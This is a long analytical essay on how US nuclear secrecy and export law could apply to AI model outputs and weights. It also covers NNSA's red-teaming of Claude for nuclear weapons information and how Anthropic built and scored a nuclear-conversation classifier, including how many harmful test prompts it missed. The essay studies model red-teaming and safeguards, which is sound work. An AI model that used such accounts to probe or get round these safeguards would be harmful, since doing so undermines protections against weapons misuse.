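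The phrase "all data" cannot be read quite literally, because it would then include wrong bomb designs, which still concern the design of atomic weapons. A language model can write a thousand bomb designs in an afternoon, most of them nonsense, and a novelist can invent one in a paragraph, so classifying them all would protect nothing. DOE's "undue risk" test offers a sensible way to exclude designs that cannot work, since they usually pose very little risk.

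But a design can be wrong in places and still reveal a secret. Howard Morland's draft contained serious technical errors, and Judge Warren blocked its publication because of the concepts Morland got right. The Livermore design is still secret even though the laboratory's calculations disagreed with two of its figures. Knowing that an approach fails can also help a weapons programme, so a reliable list of bad designs, with reasons, might be more sensitive than any single design on it.

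Verification therefore affects an answer's value more than its legal status. As with the Livermore design, the answer becomes much more useful once someone with secret knowledge confirms it. For that reason, the Code of Federal Regulations forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy or classification of suspected secrets in the open literature.

This leaves AI developers with few people to ask. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that experts consider nuclear risks from AI difficult to assess without highly classified information. The experts recommended concentrating on the security of nuclear facilities and materials instead. That is good advice for preventing nuclear terrorism, since nobody can make a bomb without nuclear material, but it doesn't help a company find out whether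 its model has produced Restricted Data.

### Secrets from public sources

Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability even if a model only synthesises public sources. That estimate seems too high. They rely on the *Progressive* case and describe Morland's information as publicly available, but Judge Warren found that some of it was not, so the case did not settle whether synthesising only public sources can create liability.

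Under DOE's rule, whether a model's output is Restricted Data depends on how the model uses its sources. A fact that DOE has declassified is not Restricted Data when the model repeats it, but a secret that somebody leaked or an official released by mistake still is. If the model combines two unclassified facts into a classified statement, a classification officer can classify the output by association. If it works out something that none of its sources contain, the output is new information, which DOE presumes to be Restricted Data if it fits the definition.

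Officials must still weigh how widely known a fact is. If DOE has already declassified a subject, the director of its Office of Classification cannot classify new information in that subject that is already widespread in the open literature. A model is therefore fairly unlikely to output Restricted Data by repeating an encyclopedia article, but it could do so by connecting ten obscure papers.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that Anthropic's model Claude has any nuclear secrets to reveal. According to the institute's summary of her view, a large language model is only as good as its training data, so a filter that stops Claude from revealing nuclear secrets is pointless if Claude never had access to them. Khlaaf was talking about the filter, not the Act, but if she is right, the Act will rarely apply to a model's output.

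The usual reply is that a model may derive a secret without having seen it, as the Livermore physicists did. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, calling language models "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". However, Altman has a commercial interest in such models, and the physicists were unusually able and had a weapons laboratory to run their calculations. Whether a particular model can do the same is an empirical question, and if it can, the public is unlikely to see the evidence.

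Khlaaf's objection is strongest for facts that somebody had to measure. DOE presumes, for example, that certain properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are secret. A model might estimate these properties, but it cannot confirm the estimates by reading and reasoning. Her objection is weaker where it assumes that the training data contains no secrets. Some of the documents that officials declassified by mistake in the 1970s may well be on the internet, so a developer could have trained a model on secrets without knowing it.

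### Whether weights contain a secret

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains that model weights are "just numbers" and produce text only with the help of separate software. This does not put them outside the Act. An encrypted or compressed file is also just numbers until a program opens it, and DOE's definition of "matter" covers any representation of data "regardless of physical form". The main criminal provision in the U.S. Code applies to "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data". It also lists a "model" among the things that can hold Restricted Data, although Congress surely meant a physical model when it passed the Act in 1954.

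It matters whether the weights store the secret or the model works it out afresh. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes weights as essentially a model's "knowledge", which fits memorised text quite well. If a short question reliably brings out a secret sentence from the training data, the weights contain that sentence much as a compressed file would. But if the model reaches the secret only after a long series of searches and calculations, its weights contain an ability, like the one a physicist gains from an education. Nobody considered the physicists Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden classified when they arrived at Livermore, although they soon proved able to design a bomb.

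Zhang and Henderson describe information as "embedded" in weights, a word that suits memorisation better than derivation. They treat AI systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research as a separate problem, and say it is unclear when such synthesis becomes born classified. Many real cases will fall between the two. One rough test would be how much the questioner has to supply. If an innocent one-line question is enough, the secret is probably in the weights, whereas a questioner who must guide the model through twenty steps has done part of the derivation. But a successful test would create more Restricted Data, so people with clearances would have to run it in a secure place.

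Zhang and Henderson also suggest that only the weights "attributable to" the nuclear information might be secret. To apply that idea, somebody would have to find one fact among billions of numbers. But under DOE's rule on compilations, officials never mark portions separately, so if DOE treated a set of weights as a compilation, the whole file would be secret.

Their distinction between open and closed models is also hard to find in the Act. They say that a model might not be born secret if the developer can prevent it from communicating secrets. But a document in a locked safe is still classified. Likewise, a file of weights that contains a secret still contains it on the company's own server, and filtering the model's answers does not change the file. Filtering does affect whether the company communicates the secret, so their practical conclusion can still hold. A developer that filters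 answers well discloses very little, while one that publishes the weights gives up control over what people can extract from them. Even so, a company with a perfectly filtered model might still possess Restricted Data that none of its staff has clearance to see.

### Who communicates the secret

The model itself cannot commit an offence under the Act. The Act's definition of a "person" includes individuals, corporations and foreign governments, and ends with "other entity". Everything else on the list is a human being or an organisation, so a court would be unlikely to read "other entity" as including software.

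If the model is closed, the company that runs it is the obvious candidate for liability. The offence applies to whoever has possession of, access to or control over Restricted Data and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it to any person. The company's servers hold the answer and send it to the user, so "transmits" fits even if no employee has read the text. Unlike a telephone company, which transmits conversations it didn't compose, the AI company trained the system that wrote the answer, decided who could use it and chose the safeguards.

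Users are mainly recipients. Acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only with hostile intent, so a user who asks out of curiosity commits no crime. A user with that intent may be guilty of an attempt even if the model refuses to answer. A user who forwards the answer to a friend or posts it online is communicating it, and is subject to the same legal test as the company.

Responsibility is less clear if another business builds a product on the developer's model. The developer's servers still generate the text, but the other business deals with the user and may have added its own filters or turned off optional ones. Both arguably have "control over" the answer. The Act does not specify how to divide responsibility between them, and their contract would not bind a prosecutor.

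### What a developer must know

Prosecutors would have to charge a developer without hostile intent under the provision that requires "reason to believe" the information would be used to do harm. Zhang and Henderson point out that Anthropic warned in October 2024 that AI was "substantially closer" to posing real cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks than a year earlier. They think the government could use such statements, together with Warren's loose treatment of the requirement, to show that a developer had reason to believe its model's output could do harm.

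A company's general warning is poor evidence that it had the "reason to believe" the Act requires. The Act refers to reason to believe that "such data" will be used, meaning the particular Restricted Data that the defendant communicated. A company that says it expects future models to be dangerous has said nothing about a particular answer its current model gave a user. By contrast, the editors of *The Progressive* knew which article was in dispute, and DOE had warned them about it twice. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court also read similar words in the Espionage Act as requiring bad faith. If courts read the Atomic Energy Act the same way, a company's public warnings and filters would count in its favour.

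A company's legal position gets worse as its knowledge becomes more specific. Suppose its testers find that the model answers questions about weapon design suspiciously well, and the company releases it anyway. The testers may still not know that any answer is both true and secret. But if DOE then writes to say that certain answers contain Restricted Data, and the company keeps supplying them, a judge who followed Warren would probably find the necessary "reason to believe". A stricter judge would also want evidence that somebody was likely to use the information, which is harder to find when the users are anonymous.

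If courts accepted general warnings as proof of what a company believed, companies would have a good reason to test less and publish less about what they found. This is a serious objection to that part of Zhang and Henderson's argument, at least on policy grounds. The government can avoid the problem by seeking an injunction, which would not necessarily require such proof. Prosecutors would still have time to build a criminal case, since the U.S. Code allows ten years to bring charges for communicating or acquiring Restricted Data.

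### Ten public papers and one secret

Suppose a student in Ohio, with no bad intentions, asks a chatbot a question about nuclear physics. The AI company behind the chatbot has no government contract. The model draws on ten published, unclassified papers, and its answer connects two findings that nobody had connected in print. The student shows the answer to a family friend who designs weapons and has a clearance, and the friend recognises the connection as a secret.

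If the model is closed, the company's server generated the answer and sent it to the student. On the born-secret reading, the answer was Restricted Data before either had read it, although under DOE's rule only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide whether it is. Neither the company nor the student has committed one of the main offences, since neither had hostile intent or any reason to expect a harmful use. The friend is in the most awkward position, because telling the student that the answer is right, or even that it is secret, could itself disclose classified information. The friend can safely report it to DOE. DOE then has the problem Norris Bradbury described in 1946, because asking the student and the company to delete the answer would tell them that it contained something sensitive.

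The company also has a copy of the answer in its log. DOE's rule covers electronic data "at rest", so the log is classified matter if the answer is Restricted Data, and the engineers who can open it have no clearances. None of the Act's main offences covers merely holding such a record in good faith. But an employee in a foreign office might open it, which would send the secret abroad. The company might also train its next model on old conversations, which would put the secret in the training data, and Khlaaf's premise would no longer hold for that model.

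The Act's offence of tampering with Restricted Data would not prevent deletion of the log entry, because it requires hostile intent and covers only material used in certain nuclear work, such as research that the government conducts or funds. But DOE might prefer to have the log, since it could show whether other users had received the same answer. According to Zhang and Henderson, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could use a subpoena to examine the outputs of a developer's model.

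The weights may not contain the secret. If the model found the ten papers with a search tool while answering, the weights probably supplied only the ability to connect them. If the papers were in its training data, officials would need to question the model further to find out whether the weights already stored the connection. Either way, officials would gain little by classifying the weights, because the company controls every copy and DOE could ask it to block answers on that point. But the company would need some idea of what to block, so DOE might have to give at least one company employee a clearance.

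The student's own copy is the hardest to control. Receiving it was not a crime, but the student has no clearance and therefore, on Quist's reading of the Act, no right to keep it. Once DOE has explained this, the student can no longer plead ignorance, and posting the answer online would look much like Morland's case. DOE could ask for an injunction, but it would have to act quickly because the student could publish the answer in seconds.

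The Act's duty to report inventions now covers any discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy, but it fits this example badly. The person who made the discovery has 180 days to report it, and the drafters evidently assumed that there would always be such a person. Here, the student only asked a question, the company never saw the answer, and the model is not a person.

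Suppose the student instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a laptop. The output is the same text and has the same classification, but the developer did not send it and will never see it. Legally, the answer resembles an entry in the student's own notebook that the student has not yet shown to anybody. Any log is also on the laptop, so no company can search its records for similar answers, and DOE has no way of learning about this one if the friend says nothing.

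The developer's only act was to publish the weights, perhaps a year earlier. It communicated Restricted Data only if the weights contain the secret itself, not just the ability to combine papers. In that case, it communicated the secret to everyone who downloaded the file, but it committed the offence only if it had reason at the time to expect a harmful use. A developer that keeps the file online after a warning from DOE is in a much worse legal position, as is any website that knowingly hosts a copy.

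A court could order American websites to remove the file, but that would not recover the copies people had already downloaded. DOE would also have trouble writing the required notice in the *Federal Register*. If it named the model, any foreign government would know which model to query, but if it left out the name, people who had the file would not know to delete it.

If the student lived in Toronto, DOE could do even less. Its rule has the Secretary decide whether to classify information that "persons in the United States" generate privately. The Act's definition of Restricted Data has no geographical limit, so on a literal reading the student's answer would be just as secret. In practice, the United States would have to ask Canada for help.

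### Export rules for model outputs

Export controls can also apply to a model's answers. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the NSA employee J. A. Meyer cited against cryptographers in 1977, cover "technical data" about military equipment. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses. According to Just Security's analysis, both already apply to AI outputs because their definitions depend on what the information is for rather than who or what wrote it.

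| | Atomic Energy Act | Export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nuclear weapons, special nuclear material and its use for energy | Military equipment, and a wide range of civilian technology with military uses |
| Restricted recipients | Anyone without authority, including Americans | People abroad and foreign nationals in the United States, depending on nationality and destination |
| Public information | Can remain secret until the government declassifies it | Exempt if it meets the rules' tests for "public domain" or "published" information |
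| State of mind | Intent or "reason to believe" for the main offence | None required for civil penalties |

The Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in the ITAR, tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of military equipment. Each model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate, and they kept the categories secret to avoid helping others repeat the test.

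This test is useful evidence that models can produce legally controlled information, but weak evidence about Restricted Data. Technical data under the ITAR need not be secret, so a model's output can violate the export rules even if many engineers already know the information. The test also depended on one specialist's judgment of how the rules would apply. Nobody has published a comparable test for Restricted Data, and anyone who ran one successfully would probably have to keep the results secret.

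Just Security's analysis treats the company that develops and runs a closed model as the exporter, because the company decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. The user receives the data, so the user cannot be the exporter. Civil liability is strict, so a company may be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. The analysis does not cover open-weight models. Its conclusions seem reasonable, but the State and Commerce departments had not confirmed them in authoritative guidance when it appeared.

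The exemption for public information is narrow. A model may combine public facts into something that nobody has published, and under the ITAR, information counts as public only if it is published through certain channels, such as bookshops and public libraries. A chatbot's answer to one user isn't published merely because anyone can use the chatbot. The student in Ohio might therefore bring the answer within the EAR's exemption for published information by posting it on a public website, but the same post could be a crime under the Atomic Energy Act.

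An early version of a model, without safeguards, may also give controlled information to the developer's own foreign employees. The export rules treat this as an export even if the employee and the model are both in California. Lawfare, a legal website, notes that the ITAR is so broad that it also causes trouble for people who evaluate AI models, because even informal discussions with foreign nationals can raise the same problem. Companies can manage the risk by screening staff and recording who used which model. These measures would not be enough for Restricted Data, because even American employees need a clearance to see it.

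Developers can't reliably check each answer against the export rules, since that takes expert analysis and users can lie about where they are. Blocking every subject on the control lists would make a model useless for much ordinary engineering. Blocking is less of a problem under the Atomic Energy Act, because few customers need help designing nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that its classifier for nuclear conversations was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests, so a developer can block most of this narrow subject without making its product much less useful.

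On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to suspend access to two entire models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Hoefer (2026) reports in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the company disabled both models because it could not reliably screen users by nationality. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two grounds for the order: a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports.

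The department had already used letters of this second kind, which are an informal tool, to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic said that the government had lifted the restrictions on it by 1 July, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Digital Journal, *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026).

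This episode makes officials less likely to turn first to the Atomic Energy Act if a new model alarms them. The Commerce Department restricted access to the models without having to classify any answer, whereas DOE would have to identify a secret and get the signature of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. However, export law has a large gap because, unlike the Atomic Energy Act, it can't stop an American company from giving nuclear information to an American user.

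### State law and the lack of federal guidance

If the Atomic Energy Act does cover AI outputs, it may pre-empt, or override, some state laws on AI. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have made developers liable for certain catastrophes, including mass casualties from nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and Henderson, discussing the bill, suggest that federal law may already leave states no room to regulate nuclear information risks, partly because the Act has no "savings clause" to preserve state powers. This goes too far, because the Act's section on cooperation with the states preserves their authority to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court also allowed punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination at a federally licensed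 plant. A state law that decided which nuclear facts a model may reveal would be vulnerable, since that is DOE's job. A law that made companies pay for deaths after an attack would have a better chance of surviving, and nothing in the Act displaces state rules on biological or chemical weapons.

Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises nuclear secrecy questions, and to tell developers how to test for them. They consider this most urgent for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after release. They doubt whether controlling information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments may need to focus on later steps towards a weapon. For now, a developer that suspects a problem has to approach officials privately. Zhang and Henderson think this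 may work for a few large companies, but that smaller developers will need a proper procedure as their models improve.

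## Nuclear tests of Claude by the National Nuclear Security Administration

Anthropic took its nuclear questions to officials in 2024, and that April the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme, began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of the company's model Claude. This is the best-documented case of a government testing a commercial AI model on nuclear weapons, although the public still doesn't know what the testers found.

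### The first tests

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the programme public in November 2024. NNSA had started with Claude 3 Sonnet, and the pilot was due to run until February 2025, which gave the agency time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. NNSA staff red-teamed the model by posing as people who wanted to misuse it, for example to develop a weapon.

The tests took place in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed nobody had run a frontier model in such an environment before. The setting mattered because a weapons designer's question can itself reveal a secret. On the ordinary Claude service, the question would pass through a private company's servers, where people without clearances might read it. In a secure environment, the government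 can keep control of both the question and the answer.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that NNSA was still evaluating its models, but it did not name any model later than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The 2024 memorandum and what remains of it

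In October 2024, six months after the tests began, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, later known as NSM-25. It put NNSA in charge of the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, was to run voluntary tests for other dangers, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

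The text released by the White House required NNSA to develop facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data. NNSA also had to arrange the technical and legal means of moving government, open-weight and proprietary models into these facilities quickly. It had to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at the right classification level. Testers were to examine each model largely as the developer supplied it and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training that might bring out more of its abilities.

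DOE had to send the President an assessment at least once a year, including recommendations for any steps needed to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The White House had therefore accepted by 2024 that an evaluation of an AI model might uncover a problem under the Act. It did not specify whether the model, its answers or the test would need protection. None of these assessments appears to be public.

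Another provision directed DOE, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to reconsider how they declassify documents, because AI systems had shown that they could extract hidden information from redacted and anonymised data. This could be a problem for documents like the Livermore reports, in which censors left a good deal of text around the redactions.

Almost none of this remains in published policy. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The new memorandum does not order anyone to test models for nuclear risks. It directs the Energy Secretary and other officials to form partnerships with willing companies to secure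 American AI technology against attack and theft, which may include joint red-teaming. A classified annex was due by early September and may contain more.

NNSA has therefore lost its public mandate, along with the 30-day deadline and the annual assessment. It can probably keep testing models without them, since it was testing Claude before the 2024 memorandum. But it needs a company willing to supply its models and an administration willing to deal with that company.

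The administration's willingness came into doubt in February 2026. After a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson said that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

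The result of that review does not seem to be public. Testing a product for dangers is arguably different from using it, and NSPM-11 makes something like this distinction. Under the memorandum, agencies must end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but waivers of up to a year can cover "test and evaluation arrangements". Some classified cooperation with Anthropic also went ahead. In June an official described a recent exercise in which the company and US intelligence agencies used Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in classified government computer systems (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). That was a cyber exercise, so it is only indirect evidence about the nuclear tests.

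### Why an expert's verdict can be the secret

Suppose a tester asks Claude the same question five times and gets five different figures, all worked out from public papers. A reader without inside knowledge can't tell which figure, if any, is correct. If a weapons designer then writes "correct" beside the fourth, anyone who sees the page learns a fact about nuclear weapons. Crossing out the other four would reveal the same fact.

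The Department of Energy (DOE) has a rule against confirming suspected secrets, which is meant to prevent this kind of disclosure. *“No Comment” Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature*, a 2014 DOE bulletin for people with clearances, defines a forbidden "comment" as any activity that would help an outsider find a secret, or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. Training slides from EFCOG, a group of DOE contractors, still taught the policy in 2023.

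Under the bulletin, reading an unmarked article that contains a secret, or sending it to a colleague, does not count as a comment. An employee may collect articles about uranium centrifuges, but must not keep a collection of only those that contain secrets, because the selection would identify the secrets. An employee who notes in the margin that a passage is accurate must have the copy reviewed and, if necessary, marked as classified. Deliberately confirming a secret can lead to administrative or criminal penalties.

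Even a refusal to answer can reveal a secret. If an official talks freely about nine subjects and says "no comment" to the tenth, listeners will know that the tenth involves a secret. The bulletin therefore suggests refusing to discuss any information of that type, whether or not the particular fact is secret.

As an exception, an official may tell the person who submitted a document for classification review what the result was. An AI developer that sent DOE a worrying answer might therefore learn whether it was classified. The official still could not say whether the answer was technically right, although classification would strongly suggest that it was.

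Strictly, the policy covers only the open literature, which does not include Claude's answers in a secure test, but its reasoning also applies to them and limits what NNSA can tell Anthropic about the results. If the company had the questions and Claude's answers, even a total score could reveal secrets, since a perfect score would confirm every answer. Without them, a score reveals much less. Consistent with this reasoning, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety report published with those models in May 2025, that it received only high-level metrics and guidance from NNSA and did not publish the results.

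### Building a content classifier from both sides

A company can build a safeguard from a list of general guidance, even if it never learns which answers were right. In August 2025, Anthropic described how it did this when it announced a classifier for nuclear conversations. The classifier works much like a spam filter, but looks for conversations that may be attempts to develop a nuclear weapon.

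NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude, then used what they learned to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", features that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA deliberately wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic did not name the level, but the list is probably unclassified, because the company built it into software that runs on ordinary customer traffic and offered to help other developers do the same.

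The indicators sort conversations by what the user seems to be trying to do. A list that separated secret facts from public ones would have been more precise, but NNSA could hardly have shared it. If the content classifier flagged a question only when the true answer was secret, each flag would confirm that a secret existed.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a working content classifier. Neither side could supply real examples to test it on, because NNSA had to keep some of its information secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They used synthetic prompts instead, which are invented messages of the kind a user might send. NNSA provided some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. The total was over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

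Anthropic ran the prompts through the content classifier and sent the results to NNSA. Officials checked whether each score matched the prompt's correct label, harmful or benign. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the process. This let NNSA correct the company's mistakes without explaining the weapons physics behind the corrections.

The same two organisations wrote the indicators, produced the test prompts and decided the labels, so the test measures how well the software applies their shared idea of a dangerous conversation. People working on a real weapons programme might ask questions that neither organisation had thought of. Anthropic also refined the software through repeated rounds of testing, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing.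 Anthropic has not said whether it kept the final test prompts separate from those it used to develop the software. If it did not, the published scores are probably too high.

### What the 96 percent figure means

The headline figure of 96 percent is the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that the content classifier labeled correctly (96.2 percent before rounding). The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

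These figures reveal roughly how Anthropic made up the test. Since there were no false alarms, all the errors were harmful prompts that the software missed. They made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the harmful ones:

share of prompts that were harmful = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73

Nearly three quarters of the prompts were therefore harmful. If there were about 300, the software missed around 11 of about 220 harmful prompts and correctly let through about 80 harmless ones.

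A test on 80 harmless nuclear conversations is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. Software that wrongly flagged 3 percent of such conversations would still have about a 9 percent chance of flagging none of the 80. The test was too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

False alarms matter more in practice than in the test because hardly any real users are trying to build a bomb. Suppose that one in a thousand nuclear conversations is dangerous, and that the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones, but it would also flag 999 harmless ones. More than nine out of ten flags would be wrong, even though the software was right about 99 percent of the time. (The one-in-a-thousand and 1 percent figures are only illustrations,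 since Anthropic has published no such rates for real traffic.)

### What happened with real users

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the content classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experiment. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step it calls hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With the extra context, the system correctly classified them as harmless discussions of current events.

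Two-stage review makes sense for rare events because the first stage can raise some false alarms if the second removes most of them. But with two stages, the test scores measure only part of the system people encounter. Anthropic did not give an error rate for the two stages together.

Anthropic's evidence that the software catches dangerous conversations came from some of its own red-teamers, who were sending Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the new software was running. The software flagged these prompts correctly. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, since the testers were not trying to match NNSA's list. But they were still imitating dangerous users, and the announcement did not mention any real attempt to develop a weapon. Missed conversations are even harder to count, because the company would have to find them some other way.

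### What crossed the boundary

Neither side has published a list of what is classified, so the first two rows below are inferences from the secure setting and the subject of the tests.

| Item | Who has it | What the public has seen |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA's red-teaming prompts | NNSA, probably as classified information | Nothing |
| Claude's answers to them | NNSA, probably as classified information where they concern weapons design | Nothing |
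| NNSA's assessments | NNSA, with high-level metrics and guidance going to Anthropic | No findings |
| Risk indicators | NNSA and Anthropic | A one-sentence description |
| NNSA's example prompts | NNSA and Anthropic | Nothing |
| Synthetic test prompts and their labels | Anthropic, which shared the results with NNSA | The approximate number and the overall scores |
| Real users' conversations | Anthropic | A general account of some false alarms |
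| The content classifier | Anthropic, which planned to share its approach with other developers | A description of how it was developed |

Officials have ample legal grounds for keeping the prompts, answers and assessments secret. Ordinary classification covers the prompts and assessments, which NNSA wrote itself, and the Atomic Energy Act may cover Claude's answers. NNSA can also choose to write for readers without clearances, as it did with the indicators. It kept the evidence secret but released enough practical guidance for a private company to act on.

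Anthropic could therefore publish much about its safeguard but almost nothing about the danger it addresses. A reader can't tell from the announcement whether Claude gave NNSA's testers a serious weapons secret, a few helpful hints or only textbook physics. The content classifier doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic and NNSA might have built it as a precaution for later models.

### Developers without classified access

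A company that tests its models without NNSA's help has to rely on unclassified information. OpenAI wrote in its December 2024 system card for o1 that it had no access to classified information or Restricted Data for its evaluations, and that this limited its ability to assess some steps in developing a weapon. It added that a comprehensive assessment would require DOE's collaboration. Anthropic relied more on the government. According to its May 2025 system card, it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own and left them to NNSA.

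Unclassified tests are more useful for ruling danger out than for measuring it. A model that fails undergraduate questions about nuclear physics is unlikely to help a weapons designer. If it answers them all, the company's staff can't tell whether its knowledge stops at the limit of the public literature or goes well past it.

Other developers might have got help from the Frontier Model Forum, through which Anthropic planned to share its approach. But the Forum's January 2026 paper largely avoided weapons design. It drew on workshops that the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. To avoid the need for classified access, the workshops concentrated on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The paper mentioned content classifiers only briefly, as one of several possible safeguards.

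The experts at these workshops also gave a technical reason to focus on other risks. They thought knowledge that is harmful by itself is easier to identify in biology or chemistry. In the nuclear field the main obstacle is getting the material, so an AI model might do more harm by helping someone plan a theft than by explaining how a bomb works. If the experts are right, NNSA and Anthropic built a good safeguard against one of the less important risks, at least where terrorists are concerned. For a government that already has enriched uranium, however, design knowledge may be one of the main things still missing.

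The Frontier Model Forum's change of subject did not entirely avoid the secrecy problem. The Forum acknowledges in its paper that information about security procedures, weak points and likely threats at nuclear sites is often sensitive or classified as well. Without that information, developers find it hard to design realistic tests or decide which results should worry them. The Forum therefore wants AI companies and nuclear experts to develop evaluations that do not use sensitive or classified information. It also promises on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page to release material only after experts have reviewed it.

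### Trusting criteria nobody can see

Outsiders can't examine the NNSA programme's evidence that Claude might be dangerous, so it is hard to answer Khlaaf's doubt that Claude has any nuclear secrets to reveal. They also can't check the indicators, so they don't know whether the content classifier detects the right material or whether it also flags legitimate work by students, historians and arms control researchers.

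The arrangement also lets Anthropic present its products as both powerful and responsible, and lets NNSA show that its expertise is relevant to a new technology. These incentives are a reason to want an independent check, though they are not evidence of bad faith.

The government's wider testing of frontier models has drawn similar complaints. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a September 2026 lawsuit against federal agencies, and criticism from the group Protect Democracy, over how little the agencies disclose about their safety tests. Officials could allegedly use the testing framework to hide manipulation and corruption. The nuclear programme has a better reason for secrecy than most, since its questions and answers could help someone build a bomb, but secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect.

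Anthropic replies that no private company could assess these risks alone. NNSA knows which information is dangerous, Anthropic knows how to build the software, and sharing the indicators let them combine that knowledge without exposing secrets or customers' data. This defence of the division of labour is persuasive, because a company that guessed at the indicators would probably miss some dangerous conversations and block more harmless ones. Publishing the full list would also help people who wanted to avoid detection.

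But the reply justifies keeping only the prompts, answers and indicators secret. NNSA could publish which models it has tested, how many specialists took part and whether it has ever asked a developer to delay a release, without revealing any weapons information. Anthropic could publish how often its reviewers overturn a flag. People with clearances but no stake in the programme could examine the rest. GAO did something similar in 1979, when it published the error rate in DOE's declassification work without revealing the secrets.

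## AI findings about biological and chemical weapons

Congress has never passed a born-secret law for biology or chemistry. If a scientist or an AI model works out how to make a virus more dangerous, that information is not automatically classified. Officials can classify it only if the government owns, produced or controls it. Otherwise, they can ask for it to be kept secret, withhold research money or try to apply export rules. Scientists, companies and journals have mostly decided for themselves what to leave out.

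### Directive 189

The Reagan administration set the rule for federally funded research in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It issued the directive because it feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study had found that open university research contributed little to its loss. The directive therefore kept the results of "fundamental research" unrestricted as far as possible. It defined this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development.

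If national security requires control of research results, the government must classify them. An agency must consider whether to classify the work before awarding a grant, and must review its grants periodically afterwards. Officials may not restrict unclassified results unless a statute allows it. The Atomic Energy Act does, so the directive did not change the rules on nuclear secrecy. In biology, officials usually have to either classify results or allow open publication.

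The directive is poorly suited to unexpected results. In 2001, researchers studying pest control accidentally found a change to the mousepox virus that made vaccination useless in mice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. An official reading the original grant application could hardly have predicted the result, which raised fears that someone could do the same with smallpox. Quist's rationale for the born-secret reading is based on unexpected results like this one.

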